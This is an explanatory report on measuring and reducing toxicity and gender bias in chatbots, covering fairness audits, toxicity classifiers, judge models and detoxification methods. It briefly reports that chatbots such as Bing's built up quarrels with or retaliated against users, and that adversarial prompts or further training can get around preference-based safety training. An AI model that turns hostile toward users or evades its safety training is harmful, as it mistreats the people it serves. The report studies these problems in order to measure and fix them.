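Coppolillo and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash read the descriptions of agents that had written toxic comments. About 68% of these agents had no explicit instruction to be toxic, so such instructions can't explain why most of them were. But a description can steer an agent toward toxicity without being toxic itself. A "jealous ex-boyfriend" or a "fearless political debater" would probably pass Gemini's check and still end up in quarrels.

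Subject matter complicates these results, as it did with the prompts from web pages. Of the descriptions Gemini flagged, 61% involved sexual content and 23% involved hate, so some of the apparent mirroring may just be sexual comments under sexual posts.

On this evidence, the number of toxic posts an agent has answered is a useful warning sign, but there is only weak support for the claim that toxic exposure accumulates and changes the agent. A fairer test would compare the same agent's comments on toxic and clean posts about the same subject, which would hold the agent's description constant. Randomly assigning posts to agents would be even better, but only the platform's owners or someone with a copy of the agents could do that.

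### Changing only the user's name

The largest study of gender in real use is *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), by the chatbot's developer, OpenAI. It examines first-person fairness, the company's term for fairness to the person who is chatting. Most earlier fairness research was about people whom a system judges on someone else's behalf, such as job or loan applicants.

OpenAI had its models answer the same real requests for users with different names. GPT-3.5, for example, answered one request for a John and for an Amanda. GPT-4o then compared the two answers, without being shown which name went with which, and judged whether the difference reflected a harmful stereotype. The study covered six models and 66 tasks in nine domains. To protect privacy, GPT-4o also processed the private conversations, and the researchers received only general patterns. On a set of public conversations,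 its ratings for gender matched those of human raters more than 90% of the time, but agreement was lower for race.

The names made no difference to accuracy or overall quality. They led to answers with harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases, and in up to about 1% in some domains for older models. Stereotypes were most common in the "Write a story" task, probably because long, open-ended answers leave the most room for them. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest rates, while every newer model stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's training seems to have reduced the stereotypes, but the newer models differ from GPT-3.5 Turbo in too many ways to tell which change helped.

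OpenAI also reports that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. This percentage has a different denominator from the 0.1% figure because it covers only answers that changed with the name. Most of those changes were harmless. For example, ChatGPT greeted Jack with "How's it going?" and Jill with "How is your day going?" Other changes are harder to judge. Users with female-sounding names got stories with female main characters more often, which some of them might like and others might not.

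The 0.1% rate is compatible with the salary experiments, in which men got noticeably higher recommendations, because the judge model compares only one pair of answers at a time. Suppose John is told to ask for $122,400 and Amanda for $120,000. Neither answer contains a stereotype, and the difference could easily be chance. A consistent gap of that size shows up only in the average of many answers, as does the difference in the bedtime stories, which was less than one word per story. The 0.1% is therefore best read as the rate of stereotypes visible in a single pair of answers, and steady small differences could exist alongside it.

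The mix of requests also affects how much bias a study finds. Born and colleagues chose salary advice because a gap was likely there, but a name has little bearing on many of the things people ask ChatGPT to do, such as debugging a program. An average over real requests can therefore be low even if a few kinds of request have a serious problem, so OpenAI's breakdown by task is more informative than its headline figure.

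A name is also a weaker signal than a statement like "I am a woman", and not every user shares one. More importantly for jokes, OpenAI varied only the user's name, which can suggest gender or race, and didn't change the gender named in the request, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT refused more jokes about women than about men. Testing that would require repeating the procedure with "women" and "men" swapped in real joke requests.

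### Newer models and closed logs

OpenAI added a modified version of the name test to its standard evaluations. In the version described in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model in April, the user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale." The test has more than 600 prompts, all chosen because GPT-4o mini had shown high rates of bias on them. OpenAI meant these prompts to be about ten times as hard as normal requests, so it divides the result by ten to estimate the rate of bias in ordinary use.

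GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.1 and was statistically indistinguishable from GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test therefore provides no evidence that the bias shrank over those four models. OpenAI included the test again in its system card for GPT-5.6.

The new version is cheaper to run, but it is less of a record of real use because its prompts target the weaknesses of GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024. If GPT-5.5 handles fairy tales well but is biased on some other task, the test will miss that bias. Dividing by ten has the same weakness, because the hard prompts may not be ten times as hard for every model. GPT-4o is also still the judge, so the test won't count stereotypes that GPT-4o fails to detect, whichever model produces them.

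OpenAI has a method for measuring toxicity that stays closer to real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it took anonymised conversations between users and GPT-5.4, deleted the last reply from each and had GPT-5.5 write a new one. An automatic labeller then checked the new replies. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of them, or one in 1,800, might violate its harassment policy. It expected the true rate in ChatGPT to be lower because the product has safeguards beyond the model's own training.

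On OpenAI's difficult test prompts, GPT-5.5 produced disallowed harassment about 18% of the time, more than 300 times as often as in real use. The two figures don't count exactly the same thing, but most of the gap must come from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI built the difficult set from cases its models were handling badly. OpenAI warns that such error rates don't represent average use, and repeats the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It is therefore a mistake to quote a failure rate from a hard benchmark as the risk to an ordinary user.

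The 0.056% estimate also has problems. OpenAI calls the method experimental, and when it regenerated GPT-5.4's replies with GPT-5.4 itself, the measured rates still differed from those in the original conversations. The method replaces only the last reply, so another model wrote all the earlier ones. It therefore can't detect a quarrel that a model builds up through its own previous answers, as Bing's chatbot seems to have done in 2023. The figure also doesn't distinguish a reply that insults the user from one that supplies abuse the user requested about somebody else.

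The same method could still test mirroring better than any existing record does. OpenAI could select conversations that end with a hostile message, rewrite that message politely without changing the request, and have the model answer both versions. Any difference in toxicity between the answers would be an effect of the user's tone, measured on real requests. Outside researchers could do this with public conversations from 2023, but those contain requests made to much weaker models, and only the companies have logs from current products.

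## How the effects are measured, and how the measurements fail

Outside researchers can test a chatbot by sending it their own requests and counting the types of answers it gives. In the simplest such test, they check whether a model refuses "tell me a joke about women" more often than "tell me a joke about men". Even this test can mislead, because the wording, the number of trials and the tool that labels the answers can each create a false difference in refusal rates or hide a real one.

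### An audit of one joke request

A researcher first writes many versions of the request, say 80, such as "give me a joke about women" and "I need a one-liner about women for a birthday card". The researcher then pairs each with a matching version about men. All 80 are harmless, since requests for cruel jokes need a separate set.

The versions of a prompt should differ in more than vocabulary. *Say It Another Way* (2025) compared paraphrases of five specified types with paraphrases that models wrote without such guidance. The specified types revealed changes in accuracy that the unguided paraphrases did not, probably because a model without guidance stays close to the original sentence.

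The requests also shouldn't look like a test of bias. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) examined which pronouns six openly downloadable models used for a person with, for example, long hair. In roughly half of cases, the pronoun changed when the prompt mentioned gender or read like a test question, usually from "he" towards "they". Some of this is unsurprising, since asking for "the gendered pronoun" that comes to mind differs from asking for "the word". But if an audit prompt mentions fairness, the audit will measure how the model behaves after that reminder.

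The researcher then sends each request in a new conversation, with the same model version, settings and system prompt. Sending the requests in random order prevents an unannounced update from affecting only the ones about men. Because answers vary by chance, the researcher repeats each request, perhaps ten times, which makes 80 × 2 × 10 = 1,600 answers.

Every answer needs two labels, one for whether the model declined and one for whether the text contains the requested joke. One label doesn't always determine the other, as with the substitute jokes that Kim and colleagues counted as refusals.

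A judge model can also wrongly label an answer unsafe because of the text that follows a clear refusal. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take spoken input, people and a judge model each labelled 500 answers as safe or unsafe. The judge model labelled 43 answers unsafe that people labelled safe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and continued with harmless text on the same subject, such as advice on prevention.

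### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose the researcher has one answer to each request, and the model refused 40 of the 80 about women and 20 of the 80 about men. The gap is 25 percentage points. If the two sets of answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval is

gap ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

= 0.25 ± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5/80 + 0.25 × 0.75/80) = 0.25 ± 0.145

or about 10 to 40 points. The gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the audit can't distinguish a modest bias from a huge one.

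Suppose the model refused only 10 requests about women and 5 about men. It still refused requests about women twice as often, but the gap is 6 percentage points and the interval runs from about −3 to 15. The interval includes zero, so the result is compatible with no bias.

Small gaps between low refusal rates take far more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, the number needed in each group is about

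n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Reliably detecting a difference between refusal rates of 50% and 25% takes 55 requests per group, but detecting one between 7% and 5% takes about 2,200. If a study with 80 requests per group finds "no significant bias" in a model that rarely refuses, that is therefore very weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

### Comparing the twins

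The first interval ignores the fact that the requests come in pairs. Some wordings provoke a refusal whichever gender they name, and others never do, and neither kind carries any information about gender. McNemar's test uses only the pairs in which the model refused one twin and answered the other. The 40 and 20 refusals might, for example, break down like this:

| | Refused the joke about men | Told the joke about men |
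|---|---|---|
| Refused the joke about women | 18 | 22 |
| Told the joke about women | 2 | 38 |

If gender made no difference, the 24 split pairs would fall either way like coin tosses. A split of 22 to 2 or worse would happen less than once in 20,000 tries. With b = 22, c = 2 and n = 80 pairs, the paired interval is

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

or about 14 to 36 points, noticeably narrower than before. Pairing can't rescue the smaller example, though. Even if the model refused both twins in all five cases where it refused the joke about men, only five split pairs would be left. Five coin tosses all land the same way once in 16 tries.

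With ten answers to each request, the researcher should calculate one gap for each pair and treat the 80 gaps as the data. Treating the 1,600 answers as independent would make the interval too narrow, because answers to the same wording resemble one another. For the same reason, it is usually better to spend money on new wordings than on more repeats.

Testing many groups also produces false positives, because at the 5% level about one test in 20 will look significant when there is no real effect. Kim and colleagues compared 44 pairs of identities in five models, which makes 220 tests, so about 11 would reach significance even if no model were biased. Their list of speaker effects for jokes about someone else's group has a greater risk of false positives because it covers 440 tests. Of these, 36 reached the 5% level, and chance alone would produce up to about 22. One of the 36 is DeepSeek's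 greater leniency when a woman tells the joke about a man, but it barely reached that level, so it is weak evidence on its own.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For all 220 comparisons, the threshold would be about 0.02%. A researcher who had decided in advance to compare only women with men would run five tests, so the threshold would be 1%. The gaps in Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Gemini are all statistically significant at that threshold.

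### Bias scores that move with the question

*BiAxisBias* (Gan, Dong and Li, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether they agreed with each of 200 stereotypes, wording the question in five equivalent ways. In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and stereotype, the answer changed at least once with the wording.

That figure needs a baseline, since answers can change even when the prompt stays the same. On a subset of statements, answers changed in 10.5% of cases across three different wordings, and in 6.3% when the same wording was sent three times. The difference is 4.25 points, with an interval of about 1 to 7.5. So paraphrasing does have an effect, but more than half of the instability seen with three wordings would have occurred without it.

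Changing the wording moved each model's overall bias score by 5 to 14 points but left the ranking of the models mostly intact. Changing the type of test affected the ranking more. Across four ways of posing the same 200 statements, 9 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places at least once. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) also found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. A finding that one chatbot is more biased than another therefore applies only to the task tested until somebody checks other tasks.

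Gan and colleagues also tested how best to divide 200 answers per model among 360 templates. When all 200 came from one template, the score differed from the average over all 360 by 10.6 points on average. Spreading the 200 at random over the templates reduced the difference to 1.9 points and the share of model pairs ranked in the wrong order from 20.6% to 4.8%, without requiring more answers. The templates varied in task, role and mood as well as wording, so varying only the wording would probably help less.

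Whether the question mentions one group or two can matter more than any of this. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked ten models about one group at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") and then made them choose between two (Mary or James?). They scored preferences from −1 to 1, with 0 for equal treatment. On one test of gender stereotypes, absolute scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.16 when the models judged each statement separately, and from 0.51 to 0.82 when they had to choose.

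A forced choice turns a slight but consistent preference into a near-total one, because the model can't indicate how slight its preference is. When the prompt contained enough information to settle the question, results from the two formats no longer differed significantly. The high scores help reveal a hidden bias, but they don't estimate how often users will encounter it. Fulgu and Capraro found the reverse effect when GPT-4's gender gap disappeared after they had it rank harmful acts side by side, but ranking acts doesn't require the model to choose between a man and a woman. Each prompt in the joke audit asks about one group, as users' prompts mostly do.

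### Separating mirrored hostility from obedience

Measuring hostility requires a different design, because a toxic answer to a toxic message may be what the user asked for. Varying the message's tone and the requested task independently solves this problem.

| | Harmless request | Request for an insult |
|---|---|---|
| Polite wording | "Could you fix this formula, please?" | "Could you write a rude note to my neighbour, please?" |
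| Hostile wording | "Fix this formula, you useless machine." | "Write a rude note to my neighbour, you useless machine." |

A model that only follows instructions will produce toxic text in the right-hand column, equally often in both rows. A model that mirrors hostility will produce more of it in the bottom row. In an invented example, the toxic share is 1% for polite harmless messages, 60% for polite harmful ones, 6% for hostile harmless ones and 65% for hostile harmful ones. Someone reading chat logs carelessly might compare the first group with the last and find a difference of 64 points, of which tone accounts for 5.

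The left-hand column gives the cleanest evidence because the prompts there don't ask for anything nasty. It helps to add a third wording, with a harmless remark as long as the insult ("Fix this formula, it's been a long day"), to separate the effect of hostility from the effect of extra words. Crossing the factors can also reveal interactions that changing one factor at a time would miss. In a seven-model experiment of this type by Gan and colleagues, the largest interaction was between the task and the emotional tone of the prompt, though it accounted for less than 5% of the variation in answers.

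Each answer needs three separate scores, for whether it quotes an insult, agrees with it, or makes a new one. Suppose the user adds, "My colleague broke it, because women can't count." One assistant answers that it doesn't accept that "women can't count" and fixes the formula. A classifier may well flag this answer because it quotes the insult, as happened in Takács's experiment. Another assistant replies "Ha, typical" and fixes the formula. This agrees with the insult without using a toxic word. A third replies that the formula may not be the useless one here, which is a new, sarcastic insult.

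Only the third reply returns hostility. The second shows the yea-sayer effect, and the first shows neither. The scorer must also record whom an insult is aimed at, because in the right-hand column the task is to insult the neighbour, and only an insult to the user counts as mirroring.

### Toxicity classifiers

Gehman and colleagues and many later researchers scored toxicity with Perspective API, whose last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and isn't offering direct help with moving to another tool. As of early December, existing users can still score text, but nobody will be able to repeat an old measurement after the shutdown.

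Toxicity measurements made with Perspective API were already hard to repeat. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and found that Jigsaw had retrained it without version numbers that researchers could cite. When another team rescored the RealToxicityPrompts set with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a well-known benchmark. Unless the same version scored both, a model may appear less toxic than its predecessor because the classifier changed.

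Perspective's errors also follow a pattern. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it over-flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs, and replies that argue against hate, and that it misses veiled hatred. It gave one abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. It also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that the published documentation doesn't mention. This may matter as much for chatbot research, because a long reply that turned toxic in its second paragraph could still get a low toxicity score.

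The scores are also hard to read as probabilities, because Jigsaw scaled them to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a half-toxic collection, about 95% of its flags are right. Among chatbot replies of which 1% are toxic, the share is

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) used a toxicity detector to study online communities that discuss AI. In communities where people were fighting over AI, the detector missed 22 toxic posts and wrongly flagged 25, so the errors nearly cancelled out. In general AI communities, where toxicity was rare, it flagged 3.1% of posts, while human labellers flagged only 1.8%. Assistants' replies are also mostly non-toxic, so false alarms can easily make up most of their reported toxicity rate.

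The obvious replacements also have problems. Detoxify was trained on data that Jigsaw released, and according to its documentation, it scores profanity as toxic regardless of tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation tool keeps the same name when the underlying model changes, so silent updates remain a problem.

OpenAI's tool can also miss most toxic posts. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026) tested it on posts by fans of otome games, a genre of romance game. The tool found only 12% of the toxic posts on the Chinese network Weibo and 6% of those on Reddit. Its accuracy was still 89% and 95%, because most posts were clean and it correctly didn't flag them. The tool looks for categories such as hate and harassment rather than rudeness, which may partly explain the misses. GPT-4o mini found 72% and 78% of the toxic posts, while the larger GPT-4o found 40% and 10%, so a larger model isn't always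 better.

### Judge models

With Perspective gone, language models will do more of the labelling, and they make different kinds of errors. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, had Claude Haiku 5.5 label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Among comments the workers considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged as toxic 12% of those without the word "you" and 51% of those with four or more such words. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%.

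Haiku labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not when "they" replaced "you". Replacing "you" with "they" in harmless comments deep in a thread lowered the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the pronoun itself causes some of the false alarms. The bias didn't appear in a set of conversations between people and chatbots, so it is a bigger worry for studies of public threads, where Grok posts, than for studies of private chats.

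Yue and Vance also measured something very close to mirroring, in comments written by people:

risk ratio = P(toxic reply | toxic comment) ÷ P(toxic reply | non-toxic comment)

The same comments gave a ratio of 2.39 when labelled by the crowd's majority vote and 1.63 when labelled by one randomly chosen rater each. The second ratio is lower because one person's random errors weaken the measured link between a comment and its reply. Haiku's labels gave 1.80, and Detoxify's, with a cut-off of 0.6, gave 3.44.

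Detoxify's high figure comes from errors that tend to affect both a comment and its reply. Yue and Vance looked only at pairs in which people had found both harmless. If Detoxify wrongly flagged the comment, it was four times as likely to flag the reply too, presumably because the two share a subject and vocabulary. Coppolillo and colleagues used Detoxify to study the AI agents on Chirper.ai, so some of the contagion they found could be an artefact of these paired errors.

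Researchers usually defend a judge model by reporting how well it agrees with people. Raw agreement can mislead when one label is rare. If a model refuses 2% of requests, a judge that never reports a refusal will agree with people 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 0 for that useless judge. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case. One judge gave translations of the same answer the same refusal label 99.9% of the time, but its agreement was zero after a correction similar to kappa's, because the answers contained almost no refusals.

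In one study, all six judge models labelled refusals consistently across languages on violent and criminal requests, where refusals were common, with corrected agreement of at least 0.86. Refusal is therefore one of the easier things for a judge model to label. Subtler labels are less stable. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini judge twice whether each of 200 answers contained a stereotype, and its verdict changed on 12. People also disagree about subtler labels. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scored chatbot replies against a list of undesirable behaviours, agreement (kappa) was 0.71 between judge and human and 0.76 between two humans.

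Even a high kappa doesn't guarantee a correct comparison between groups, because the errors may be concentrated in one group. Yue and Vance prove that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 could report toxicity either rising or falling steadily through a thread, regardless of the actual trend. Uneven errors could also distort the joke results. GPT-4o and the human annotator in Kim and colleagues' study disagreed on about 3% of answers. If every error had favoured the same side of the swap, the average gap would be off by about 6 points. An error of that size could explain all of Grok's gap, but not a 25-point gap between women and men.

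If a chatbot apologises more before jokes about women, a judge model that is swayed by apologies could make errors that line up with gender. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 older judge models two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. When the two answers came from different chatbots, adding the apology shifted the result by up to 15 points, and changing the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. The judges that agreed best with people weren't reliably the least affected by these changes.

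A researcher can check the joke audit's judge with little extra work by adapting Yue and Vance's pronoun test. The researcher swaps "women" and "men" in both the request and the finished answer, then has the judge label the pair again. If labels change more often after the swap than when the judge relabels unchanged pairs, the judge is reacting to gender. People should also label a random sample from each side of the swap, so that the researcher can compare the judge's error rates for jokes about women and jokes about men.

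## Trials of ways to stop a model taking up toxicity

Developers can reduce toxic output by changing the training text, training the model further, steering it as it writes, or checking what it has written. The methods researchers tried in 2020 and 2021 all reduced toxicity, but by a smaller share after toxic prompts than after clean ones. The stronger methods also made models worse at handling harmless text about minorities.

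### Early trials on toxic prompts

Gehman and colleagues tried several methods on GPT-2, a base model from 2019, using their half-sentences from the web as prompts. The crudest method, a word filter, sets the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero. A gentler version raises the probability of words typical of non-toxic text. Another method changes the model itself by training it further on non-toxic documents. Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM) attaches a small toxicity classifier to the model's internal state and adjusts that state at each step to make a toxic next word less likely.

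The table shows the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Favouring non-toxic words | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |
| PPLM | 49% | 17% |

The word filter did little, presumably because a sentence can be toxic without containing a listed word. PPLM looks best, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of the usual 0.2, so the researchers had it write only 10 per prompt instead of 25. This gave it fewer chances to produce something toxic. If every continuation carried the same risk, a 49% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 10 would become 1 − 0.51^2.5, or about 81%, in 25.

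A later trial suggests that PPLM's true effect was small. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested PPLM on a DeepMind model with 1.4 billion parameters, along with two kinds of filter. The strictest training filter removed every document with a toxicity score above 0.05, and they trained a new model on the 22% of the original collection that remained. The output filter had the model write up to four continuations and returned the first that a classifier scored below 0.01, or the least toxic if none scored that low.

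| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% |
| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% |

Using both filters cut toxic output on toxic prompts by about 90%. But toxic prompts were about eight times as likely as clean ones to produce toxic output, up from twice as likely without the filters.

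Chatbots of the time also sometimes retaliated against abusive users, even when trained on clean data. In a comparison that Dinan and colleagues review, the most successful method used a classifier to check both the user's message and the model's reply, and substituted a stock answer if either was offensive.

A stock answer is safe, but it often responds to a message that doesn't abuse the assistant. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) examined the same 2023 chat records as Schneider and colleagues. Its figures imply that only about 13% of the user messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged for harassment or hate were hostile to the assistant. Many of the others asked for toxic content, such as racist jokes. A filter on users' messages would therefore mostly block requests. A developer may want that, but it isn't the same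 as stopping a model from returning insults.

### What filters do to harmless text about minorities

Human raters agreed that Welbl and colleagues' methods reduced toxicity, and their average ratings mostly rose with the classifier's scores. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that still had high toxicity scores were false alarms. Among the most strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the scores further might only have removed more harmless mentions of gay people.

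The strict training filter also reduced the model's general ability. The filtered model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on a test of predicting missing words fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Filtering worsened predictions more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, though the unfiltered model had predicted both equally well. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

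Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem in GPT-2 using perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(average of −log P(token | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options for each token. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in what the researchers call White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

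GeDi, a method that steers word choice with a second, smaller model, greatly widened the gap in GPT-2's perplexity between African-American English and White-aligned English. Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Human raters also found that all the detoxified models were more likely to go off topic when the prompt was in African-American English.

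Xu and colleagues blame the labelled comments used to train the classifiers. Raters who don't know the dialect mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments target minorities, so the classifier learns to treat the dialect and the groups' names as signs of toxicity. Refusal training can similarly teach a model to refuse prompts because they contain certain harmless words. Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which Xu and colleagues mention, could discuss Christianity but not Islam years before ChatGPT refused to joke about Muslims.

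An output filter can hide this kind of bias from the usual measurements. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts each text with a probability of at least ε, it can raise the average prediction loss on a text of *n* tokens by no more than

−ln(ε) ÷ *n*

Suppose a filter blocks 99 out of 100 texts about women, each 100 tokens long. Such texts almost disappear from the model's output, but the loss rises by at most 4.6 ÷ 100 = 0.046 per token, which looks negligible. Counting how often each group appears in the output would reveal the problem.

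### Preference training

Many recent trials use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without building a separate reward model. For toxicity, each pair contains a clean answer and a toxic one to the same prompt, and training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(clean) ÷ π₀(clean)) − log(π(toxic) ÷ π₀(toxic))])

Here π is the probability the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model assigned it, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β limits how far the model drifts from the original. The loss falls as the clean answer becomes more probable relative to the toxic one.

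The training pairs determine what the model can learn. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) pairs a sentence with a cleaner rewrite of it. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) starts from harmless-looking prompts known to lead to toxic text, and pairs answers whose toxicity scores differ by more than 0.3. The second kind of pair should teach a model not to become toxic unprovoked, but it may teach the model little about answering a user who is already hostile.

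*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) varies the judge, comparing pairs picked by an ordinary toxicity classifier with pairs picked by probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers didn't expect probes to do better for toxicity, because toxicity is visible in the text. They used toxicity to test a technique that might later help against deception.

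Assistant training, which often includes preference training, weakens the link between toxic prompts and toxic output. But Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that the protection from DPO and similar methods is shallow. Adversarial prompts can get around it, a little further training can undo it, and probes still find patterns associated with toxicity inside the model. This may be because the DPO formula rewards the model for making a toxic answer less probable, which doesn't require it to lose the ability to write one. Sepahvand and colleagues instead train the model to make its internal state for a toxic continuation more like its state for a harmless one.

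### CausalDetox: steering a few attention heads

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDetox*, also work on the model's internal state, but change only a few of its attention heads. An attention head is a small component that combines information from earlier tokens and outputs a list of numbers, called its activation. The models in their main experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters and typically 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in all. The method has five steps:

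1. Collect pairs of sentences with much the same meaning, one toxic and one not. Some pairs came from human writers, and the language model Vicuna 13B wrote the others.
2. Run the sentences through the model and record the activation of every head.
3. Estimate how far each head is responsible for toxicity.
4. Select the heads with the highest scores: 36 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, 18 in Vicuna 7B and 5 in Mistral 7B.
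5. Shift the activations of those heads whenever the model writes.

The score in step 3 is based on the probability of necessity and sufficiency:

PNS = P(toxic if the feature is present, and not toxic if it is absent)

Nobody can observe the same text both with and without a feature, so Wang and colleagues calculate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts toxicity from a head's activation and a 32-number summary of activity in all the heads. The summary stands for factors such as topic and style, which affect many heads at once. Without it, a head that responds to immigration could look like a cause of toxicity just because many toxic sentences are about immigrants.

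The shift in step 5 is

new activation = old activation + α × σ × *v*

where *v* is the average activation for non-toxic sentences minus the average for toxic ones, σ is how much the head normally varies in that direction, and α sets the strength (5 in the main experiments). In one example, the unmodified model wrote that women should submit to their husbands because it is their natural role. The steered model began the same way but called this "an outdated notion".

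The main baseline, inference-time intervention (ITI), applies the same kind of shift but selects the heads whose activations best predict toxicity. A head's activations can predict toxicity even if the head has little effect on the output. The table gives average toxicity scores from the Detoxify classifier for continuations of the most toxic set of prompts, which had an average score of 0.89.

| Model | No intervention | ITI | CausalDetox |
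|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.364 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.387 | 0.358 | 0.348 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.310 | 0.283 | 0.248 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.456 | 0.435 | 0.381 |

CausalDetox lowered the scores by 10% to 23% on these prompts and by 18% to 49% on two milder sets. Like the methods from 2020 and 2021, it tended to help less when the input was more toxic.

It beat ITI for every model on all three sets of prompts, though often by less than the variation between test runs. The abstract's "up to 5.34%" greater reduction is the gap for Qwen in the table, which is 0.0534 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 12% of ITI's score.

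The choice of heads seems to matter. In a variant that computes the shift from the examples most similar to the prompt, steering the selected heads cut toxicity by 30.9% in Llama, while steering randomly chosen heads cut it by 2.1%. Wang and colleagues say the method works on larger models, but their results for Vicuna 13B don't support this. The model's score was 0.213 without steering and between 0.204 and 0.215 with it.

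Two of the paper's authors checked the outputs without knowing which method had produced each one. They rated 24% of 60 outputs from the unmodified Llama as toxic and 18.4% of those from CausalDetox. The difference is about three outputs, which could easily be chance.

The main drawback was weaker reasoning. At the settings used for the table, accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points, for example from 51.4% to 46.7% in Llama. Fluency barely changed at those settings but fell sharply at stronger ones. With 72 heads and double the strength, Llama's toxicity fell to 0.011, but its fluency was only 0.45 out of 2, compared with 1.47 for the unmodified model. A toxicity score means little without a fluency score, because gibberish also counts as non-toxic.

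Wang and colleagues warn that people could use the method to censor marginalised groups. Such censorship wouldn't show up in average scores for toxicity, fluency and maths, so the 2021 tests on dialects and group names would be worth repeating with this method.

### Telling a model to revise its answer

Self-correction needs no access to a model's internals. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, asked Zephyr 7B to complete prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with non-toxic content. They then told it to evaluate the toxicity of its completion and write a less toxic one, and continued this for 10 rounds. Toxicity fell at first and levelled off, on average, within six rounds. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best performance in the first round and stayed there.

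Liu and colleagues explain the levelling off with a simple model, in which the text so far activates either a toxic or a non-toxic "concept" that shapes the answer:

P(answer | text) = P(answer | toxic concept, text) × P(toxic concept | text) + P(answer | non-toxic concept, text) × P(non-toxic concept | text)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a completion is toxic 60% of the time under the toxic concept and 2% of the time under the other. If the two concepts are equally likely, 31% of completions are toxic. If repeated instructions reduce the toxic concept's share to 10%, the figure falls to about 8% and stays there once the share stops changing.

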